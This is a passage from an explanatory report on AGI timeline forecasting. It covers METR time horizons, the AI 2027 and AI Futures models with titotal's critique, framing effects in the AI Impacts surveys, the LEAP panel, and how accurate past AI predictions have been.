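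The horizons are much less certain than they look on the charts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) also found that choosing another reasonable curve could double a recent model's 80% horizon.

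The growth rate of time horizons matters more for a forecast date than their current level, and it seems to be more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. One plausible error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The author also worried that more skilled people had done the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data from METR.

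Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings might be much harder than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has enough long tasks to check whether future growth will include similarly easy stretches.

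METR has been trying to build them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

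### A date from a straight line

Anyone can turn a time horizon into a date with one line of arithmetic:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, a work year is 2,000 hours, and an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one work year. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 645, which is 9.3 doublings. If the requirement is three work years, the horizon has to double 10.9 times.

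| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3 years | January 2030 | September 2032 |

Tripling the requirement delays the date by 6 to 11 months, while using the slower doubling time delays it by more than two years. With METR's 89-day doubling time, the one-year requirement is met in August 2028. The starting value matters least. If the true horizon in May was twice as long, every date moves forward by one doubling time. A newer measurement changes the dates only if it is above or below the trend.

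The required horizon is close to a pure guess. People set it as high as one year, even though programmers rarely spend that long on a single task, because METR's tasks are so tidy and real work seems to be a lot harder for AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long as figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies.

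A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it could delay the dates in the table by 20 months or by nearly three years, depending on the doubling time. But a forecaster who requires a one-year horizon because the tests are easier than the job has already allowed for some of this gap, and applying Naam's factor as well would count that part twice. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the slowdown continues, it's a more serious problem for the forecast, because requiring a longer horizon can make up for a constant gap but not for one that keeps widening.

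### The *AI 2027* model and its critic

The model behind the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 started from this kind of extrapolation to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its two main forecasters disagreed about the horizon an AI would need to reach that level, which Eli Lifland put at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks. Each gave about a 40% chance that growth would be exponential and about a 40% chance that it would be "superexponential", with every doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The model then moved the arrival date still earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research.

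Two months later titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the model and its code. titotal, a computational physicist who did this in spare time, objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, the total is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

and this covers infinitely many doublings. With the model's median of 4.5 months for the first, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, before the end of 2029. It makes no difference where the horizon starts or how long it needs to be. A Reddit user tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, when the real figure was 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date still came out in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

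The same curve changes the dates in the table above and brings them closer together. If the first doubling takes 4 months, AI reaches a one-year horizon in June 2028, a three-year horizon in August 2028 and an infinite one in September 2029. Choosing three years instead of one now moves the date by two months rather than six. A forecaster who picks this curve has little need to worry about which horizon to use, because the date depends mostly on the curve.

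titotal accepted that such a curve might do as an approximation over a few years, but thought the arguments for this one were weak. One of them was that companies used to wait months before releasing a finished model and now release it almost at once. titotal pointed out that shrinking delays make progress look faster than it really is, so the argument should count against a speed-up. The data couldn't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well up to 2025. By 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

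The allowance for AI speeding up research had a separate fault. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3% to 30%. The forecasters had set the present-day value sensibly, but hadn't noticed what their formula implied about the past.

Some of the other complaints were about how the forecasters had described their work. Their write-up of a second method, which they preferred, showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. But titotal found that the program never used the curve. It used dates that each forecaster had typed in. A popular chart of the superexponential trend also hadn't come from any version of the model.

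Lifland read the critique before publication to check it for errors. He disagreed with titotal about method and philosophy, but he conceded a good deal:

- He agreed to drop the argument about release delays.
- He said the RE-Bench curve had "informed" the dates, and promised to make this clear in the write-up.
- He said the chart was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After comparing it with actual simulations, he agreed that it wasn't representative.
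- His updated version of the model, released that June, treated the 10% as uncertain. The original had used exactly 10% in every superexponential run.

titotal made a correction too, having first claimed that the write-up left out the RE-Bench date altogether.

The authors kept the superexponential curve. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. titotal replied that a person with enough time can do almost anything, so an infinite horizon would mean succeeding at tasks no person could ever finish. Even if the authors are right, we learn little about how the trend will behave between a few hours and a few years, which determines the date.

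This sort of checking is rare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says one of the field's main weaknesses is that influential models lack independent validation, and recommends the kind of scrutiny climate models get. Almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website before a volunteer found that one of its curves wasn't connected to anything.

### The AI Futures Model

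In December 2025 the group replaced the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model. The new one still relies on METR's trend, but it ties the time horizon to effective compute rather than to the calendar. If companies run short of chips or money, the horizon grows more slowly. A simulation goes through these steps:

1. The forecaster guesses what 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs. By extending METR's trend, the program converts this into an amount of effective compute.
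2. A simulated AI company has human staff, AI coders and a limited supply of computing power. As the AIs improve, they do more of the coding, so the company can run experiments faster. They don't help with everything, because experiments also use up computing power.
3. The experiments lead to more efficient methods, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better methods and more chips raise effective compute.
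4. With more effective compute, the AIs get better at coding and at choosing experiments. The program returns to the second step and repeats the loop until the company has an Automated Coder, and then carries on towards superintelligence.

The program does this many times, drawing most of the inputs from ranges, and the median is the date by which half of the runs have succeeded. This addresses Hobbhahn's complaint about single values, although the ranges are still somebody's judgement. The group says only some of the ranges rest on data and the others are "intuitive guesses".

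After the Automated Coder arrives, the forecast depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. AIs that get better at this might improve themselves faster and faster, even without more chips or better coding. With Lifland's inputs, this happened in 38% of the runs. It didn't happen in the median case, where each doubling of research speed would have taken 20% longer than the last if only taste had been improving.

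The shape of the trend still mattered as much as titotal had found. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029. It moved to 2034 when he switched to a plain exponential trend and kept his other inputs the same. When he also set the doubling time to about four months, it moved back to 2030.

### April: one model, several inputs

The group published its first revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), in April 2026. It moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The group had adopted METR's new version of the test and added results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

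Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The straight-line calculation shows roughly how much each change moved the date. With a three-year requirement, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about 16 months. Lowering the requirement to one year brings it forward by another 6 months. The requirement probably matters less in the group's own model, because its trend speeds up over time. So most of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast seems to have come from measurements rather than from the impression.

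There is also a reasonable argument for the cut. The requirement is a guess about how useful a model with a given horizon would be, so if a model turns out more useful than its horizon suggested, the guess was probably too high. Opus 4.6 also surprised Cotra. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Still, Opus 4.6 shortened Kokotajlo's timeline twice, first by steepening the trend and then by leading him to lower the requirement. He could not have determined by measurement whether the right requirement was one year, three years or something else.

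### August: how much AI speeds up programmers

By August the group had decided that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* it said that nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about the superexponential curve. It now gave most weight to **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1.

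The simple version of this method needs three inputs. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives at 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated arrival date is May 2028.

This finish line is less arbitrary than a time horizon, but the starting point is more arbitrary. A METR study had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected a lot of help from AI had been less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate, reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. Ryan Greenblatt put the speed-up for AI research work as a whole at 1.7. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement about how to weigh these estimates. If he had used 1.2 and kept the other two inputs, the date would have been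 May 2029, and with 4 it would have been September 2027.

The full model uses the uplift figures to set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then runs the same research loop. The group also added a version that uses revenue. Revenue had been growing tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. Each forecaster then took a weighted mixture of the results from time horizons, uplift and revenue.

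The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. But he chose all the inputs himself, and all three methods share the same assumptions about chips and research. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his own inputs. The agreement would be better evidence if three people who had never discussed timelines had each supplied one set of inputs.

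### From the model's date to the forecaster's

None of the three authors adopts their model's date unchanged. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median later and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. But he shortened the expected time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, raising the chance that it takes no more than three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and manufacture of chips.

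Kokotajlo had a harder time in December because the model conflicted with his intuition that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. His final distribution was wider than the model's, with a 9% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He also mentioned private information that pointed to an earlier date, and said he expected to shorten his timeline somewhat when he revisited it in a few months.

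That last remark is strange, because someone who expects new evidence to shorten their forecast should normally shorten it straight away. If Ines is fairly sure she will say 2033 in March, she has little reason to say 2035 in December. Kokotajlo may just have wanted time to work out how much to change his forecast. His next published revision went in the direction he had predicted.

The third author, Brendan Halstead, published his first forecast in August. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He took into account early results from a test of research taste, which suggested that a recent Claude model was as good as human experts and so pointed to an earlier date. But he also thought that AI's unreliable judgement might start to hold back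 progress, and that there could be problems none of them had thought of. He had no formula for deciding how far these reasons should move the figures.

Kokotajlo's correction that month was much smaller. Events seemed to be moving at about three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*. That pace implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, so he moved the model's date one month earlier. Lifland again added time for undiscovered mistakes, but less than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

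## Do answers change with the wording of the question and the time spent on it?

The members of the AI Futures Project spend months on their figures, while the AI researchers behind one of the most widely quoted survey dates for AGI spent about 16 minutes each on a questionnaire that also covered other topics. Comparing quick surveys with slow ones might show whether extra thought changes what people believe. A survey can also test whether wording changes people's answers, whereas Ines couldn't test on herself whether she would have named a different year if her colleague had put the question differently.

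### One survey, four versions of the question

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

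No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. Software picked each person's questions at random, and on many topics it also picked one of two wordings. This makes the survey an experiment. The groups that saw the two wordings were alike on average, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the questions. Psychologists call it a **framing effect** when the wording shouldn't matter but does.

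One pair of wordings differed in how researchers gave a date. Half were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half were given three time spans (10, 20 and 40 years, in the main question) and estimated a probability for each. Each researcher therefore gave three points on a probability distribution, and someone with a settled view would give the same distribution under either wording.

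In the second pair, some researchers forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others forecast when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups had instructions to think about what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the data for AI Impacts and published the median answers to each version:

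| What machines do better and more cheaply | Years until the chance is 50% | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

The typical AI researcher's estimate of how likely machines were to outdo people at everything within 20 years of the survey, by 2043, depended on which version of the question the software had picked. Researchers who had to give a number of years for "every task" put the chance at 50%. Those who had to give a probability put it at 30%, and their median reached 50% only at the 40-year mark. Researchers who had to give a probability for "every occupation" put it at 2%.

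Grace and colleagues combined the two ways of giving a date for their headline results, which were a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

### The 69-year gap

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon or a roofer does. The occupations milestone should therefore come no later than the tasks milestone, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also had gaps of more than 60 years.

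The simplest explanation is that most respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They might have thought of essays and computer code, which AI had just become good at, when asked about "every task", and of jobs like plumbing when asked about "every occupation".

Grace and colleagues list several possible causes but don't claim to know which is right. One is that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. In the combined answers, tasks had a 50% chance by 2047 and occupations only a 20% chance by 2051. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would need to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption bad enough to stop AI from getting there (a 40% chance of avoiding it × 50%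 = 20%).

A more plausible explanation is that people misread the question. When the team tested its questions on volunteers, it got the impression that some might think occupations include physical work but tasks do not, or might take "automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced their staff. The second mistake is easy to make even with plenty of time. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the occupations milestone requires "economic deployment", although the survey's instructions had ruled that out. Respondents who made the same mistake might have had definite views about two different events.

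Misreading doesn't explain the other gap well, though. Everyone who forecast "every task" read the same definition, and the only difference was that half filled in years and half filled in probabilities. After curve-fitting, one half's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years and the other's in 34.

The order of the questions might also have mattered. Before forecasting when "every occupation" could be automated, researchers had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and many named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Considering these examples first may have made full automation seem further away.

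In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues derived a third estimate from the same data, using answers to a question about how much of the distance to human-level performance the respondent's own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median area had 19 years to go. That is much closer to the 24-year estimate from the question about tasks than to the 93-year estimate from the question about occupations. But the calculation covers each area separately, and machines could not do everything until the hardest area reached human level.

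Adamczewski thought readers would remember only one number whatever the survey team did, so he pooled the answers to the tasks and occupations questions. The median forecast became a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had evidence that people were already picking one number. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, seven gave a date. Six of these gave only the tasks date, and one gave both.

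The pooled forecast is a fair summary of confusing results, but its date of 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right if the questions mean the same thing. It also doesn't show how much individuals disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of researchers gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. Adamczewski acknowledged in a footnote that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

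### The case for asking anyway

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a short presentation of the results, objected that only 15% of the people contacted had replied, and that researchers who don't worry about AI might never have opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the project, answered this and other complaints in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that a reply rate of about 10% is normal for such a large mailing, and that a similar survey that year got 4%. She added that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have known the survey's specific content when they ignored it, and that about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey.

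Much of this defence concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, but some of it also applies to dates. The team looked up a sample of people who hadn't replied and compared them with people who had. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected machines to master every task about 11 years earlier than other respondents did. More replies from them would have moved the survey's date earlier, though probably not by much.

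Grace concedes that experts' answers change with the wording of the question. She lists the inconsistency of their predictions first among the survey's serious weaknesses, and adds that their answers differ so much that most must be quite wrong. She still thinks it is better to have the guesses of thousands of well-informed people than to rely on the unstated guesses of policymakers, but she asks readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

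Her team also deserves credit for finding the problem. If they had asked only about tasks, they would have published 2047 without the 2116 date. Most surveys and forecasting sites use a single wording, so nobody knows how much a different one would change their dates.

Grace's team has been slow to publish the results of its 2024 survey. The *FAQ* described them as "coming soon", and in April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The team's best-known date, 2047, therefore comes from October 2023, before the first reasoning models.

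### Forty-four minutes a month

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its forecasters for more effort. Its 2026 forecast of AGI by 2050 came from the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people five or six questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who worked in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 **superforecasters**, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

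Experts get $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and good written reasons. Before each question, the panellists see background information and past figures. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes a question, including the time to write a paragraph of reasons. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29. People probably spent longer than this, because the clock stopped whenever they left the page, even to look something up.

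If thinking for longer pushed people towards early or late dates, superforecasters should differ from experts in a consistent direction. They don't. In the first three waves the two groups mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. In Wave 8, the superforecasters gave AGI the same 80% chance of arriving before 2100 as the experts did, and their conditional median date was 2047, three years *earlier* than the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, in 2028 rather than 2030. (Both groups' forecasts of AI's time horizon for the end of 2026 had nearly come true before the survey closed.)

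This is weak evidence about the effect of time spent, since superforecasters differ from experts in many other ways. Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public expected less progress than experts on most questions. To test whether carelessness might explain this, the researchers compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

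Because LEAP keeps the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute can also check whether people give the same answer twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The institute reports that 74% of the participants who answered both times stayed within a point of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down. Staying within a point still allows a large change, since one point separates electricity from agriculture. Nobody can tell how much of the movement came from nine months of news and how much from answering on a different day.

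We can't tell from Wave 8 how much the wording mattered for AGI, because its published results give only one version of the question. But the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 may well have affected the answers. Someone who expected AGI in 2116 would have to give a low probability and then still name a year in this century. So no conditional date could be as late as the AI Impacts figure for occupations, whatever the panel believed.

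### A percentage that was not a probability

An earlier LEAP question had a more serious problem. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025, the institute reported these estimates as if they were probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It said the average expert saw a 28% chance of "slow" progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and outcompeting every human software engineer.

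Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of the vote isn't a probability. For example, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose one panellist, Ines, is nearly certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of her colleagues are easily impressed and will vote for "rapid" regardless. She answers 23%, although she gives rapid progress almost no chance. Another panellist, Omar, gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects everyone to agree in 2030 whatever happens. He also answers 23% if he reports the average share he expects to vote for "rapid", but zero if he reports the most likely share. You can't tell from these answers what Ines and Omar believe about AI.

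The institute asked such an odd question because there is no official statistic for "rapid progress". It planned to use the panel's later verdict as the correct answer, so that it could score the forecasts and reward the good ones. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they were about the best-matching scenario. titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, also discussed the issue. In early December 2025 Bouchard noted that the institute had changed its report. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

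The Wave 8 question about AGI also relies on the panel's later opinion, but it doesn't have this flaw. Panellists gave the probability of a definite event, namely that *more than half* of them would agree that AGI exists.

Bouchard originally objected that panellists had no option slower than the "slow" scenario, in which AI did about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours and household robots loaded dishwashers. Bouchard argued that this might lead panellists to take a lot of progress for granted. Murphy replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Without a second version of the question, neither could show how much the choice of scenarios had mattered.

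Wording can change people's answers a great deal. Bouchard cited another of the institute's studies, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being killed by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. Murphy thought this had more to do with the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, and Grace notes in her *FAQ* that she knows of only one study that has found this effect. Wording probably can't change a date for AGI by a factor of 750,000, but the difference between 20 years and 70 is still large.

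### Four months of argument

In 2022 the institute had run a much slower exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast disasters that could threaten humanity and developments that might lead to them. The participants worked in teams and went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

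Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines together with the institute, gives the forecasts as they stood on the last day. One question concerned a single AI system that could do four things:

- hold up for two hours against judges trying to tell it from a human
- answer questions in many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learn a particular Atari game from no more than 100 hours of play

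The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. On another question, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and experts gave 45.5%. At most 15 experts answered that question, and only five of them specialised in AI. But the two groups disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and they disagreed most on those about AI.

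After four months of argument, with rewards for helping others to forecast better, the groups were 14 years apart on one question and more than a factor of two apart on the other. The end-of-tournament figures don't show how far apart the groups started, but they suggest that well-informed people can listen to each other's arguments at length and still disagree about as much as people in quick surveys do.

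The discussions did make the disagreement clearer. According to one team's summary, members with early dates were extrapolating from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with late dates were thinking of 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. Another month of discussion probably wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because both sides already knew the facts and disagreed about which ones to extrapolate from. Demski and Benson-Tilsen were having a similar argument three years later.

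Long deliberation also gives people time to read other forecasts, which a researcher with 16 minutes for a questionnaire had little time to do. The same team mentioned that Ajeya Cotra had moved her dates earlier, as had forecasts on the website Metaculus. It suggested that without strong arguments to the contrary, "it may be wise to defer somewhat". That may be good advice, but it means that the tournament's forecasts were partly based on other people's.

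Perhaps four months of practice makes people less sensitive to wording. A survey that the institute sent out after the tournament suggests otherwise. One question asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the world economy growing, within a single year, to more than 115% of its previous peak. Another asked for the chance that the economy would do exactly that by 2100, without calling it transformative AI. The median answers were:

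| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

These can't all be right, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If every participant had been consistent, the medians in the second column would have been at least as high as those in the first. Some people must have given the same event a lower probability of happening by 2100 than by 2070. They probably answered the first question with their general idea of transformative AI in mind and paid little attention to the definition.

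The respondents had just spent months thinking carefully about questions like these, but they still made the kind of mistake that AI Impacts had found in people who had thought for a few minutes. They may have rushed, since the survey had no prizes for accuracy and no discussion, and came at the end of a long project.

### Comparing minutes with months

| Forecasters | Year | Typical time | Milestone | Median date |
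|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | 16 minutes | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | 2023 | 16 minutes | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Four months | Four tests of ability | 2046 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Four months | Four tests of ability | 2060 |
| LEAP, experts | 2026 | 44 minutes | Non-physical work, if by 2100 | 2050 |
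| LEAP, superforecasters | 2026 | 90 minutes | Non-physical work, if by 2100 | 2047 |

Apart from 2116, which came from a change of wording within one survey, the dates are all within 14 years of each other. They are hard to compare, though, because they are for different milestones and were given in different years. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that a quarter of an hour spent on the question is as good as four months. A system that could pass the tournament's four tests might be far from able to do most office work. LEAP's panel had also seen two and a half more years of AI progress than the AI Impacts researchers, so similar dates from the two groups may reflect rather different views of how hard AGI is.

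Comparing people within one survey doesn't help much either. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to the date people gave for "every task". People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median chance of 9% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, against 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about it may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more.

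Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people either ten minutes or ten hours to forecast AGI, with the same question and the same reading available. None of these studies did that. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people forecast more accurately when their rewards depended on it, which is some experimental evidence that effort matters in forecasting more generally. That work tested rewards rather than time, though, and measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for AGI.

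The AI Impacts survey may have come closest to testing the effect of extra thought, though by accident. It randomly assigned people to forecast either "every occupation" or "every task". The "every occupation" group had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before giving a date, and its forecast was 69 years later than the other group's. Because the wording also differed, nobody knows how much of that gap came from the extra thought. AI Impacts could find out cheaply in its next survey by giving half of the "every task" group the same four jobs to think about first.

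## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the surveys that gave earlier dates or those that gave later ones were more accurate. We can only check predictions whose dates have passed, and those were all too early. A scientist who said in 1970 that AGI would arrive in 1990 was wrong, but a colleague who said 2300 may have been wrong by more, and nobody will know until AGI arrives. Every prediction that has come due would therefore have failed even if most forecasters had predicted dates that were far too late.

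Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been, but found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and even with the precise ones it could be difficult to find out what had happened. Forecasts of test scores, revenue or jobs a year or two ahead are much easier to check, and several people have now checked such forecasts about AI.

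### AGI dates since the 1950s

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AGI predictions. It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong converted each of these to a single year. The study classed 62 of the 95 as expert predictions, and 21 of those (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else. Research on expert judgement had led them to expect this, because people judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and most people who predict AGI never do.

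The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for expertise. The study had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by each person's field, they still clustered 10 to 25 years ahead, with 36% in that range. Contrary to the earlier claim that all groups were alike, the share was 54% for people working specifically on AGI and 27% for other AI researchers.

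AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the cleaned version of the data, which has only 65 predictions. People writing before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, which fits the old joke that AGI is always 20 years away. But most of these predictions were made within 20 years of one another, and they are an odd sample. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the forecasts in the collection came from the first AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts, people who volunteer a date in public also tend to name one roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys.

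Muehlhauser thinks the early hype about AI was real but that people often exaggerate it. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The first two groups, about three in five respondents, were too early, but the third could still be right.

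It is hard to draw a lesson for new forecasts from past ones. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1965 was wrong, but the same forecast made in 2012 pointed to 2032, which is close to many current forecasts.

### Test scores

Forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, have more often been too low than too high. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI's best scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the actual scores were at the far high end of what AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus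 tournament that paid for accuracy also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

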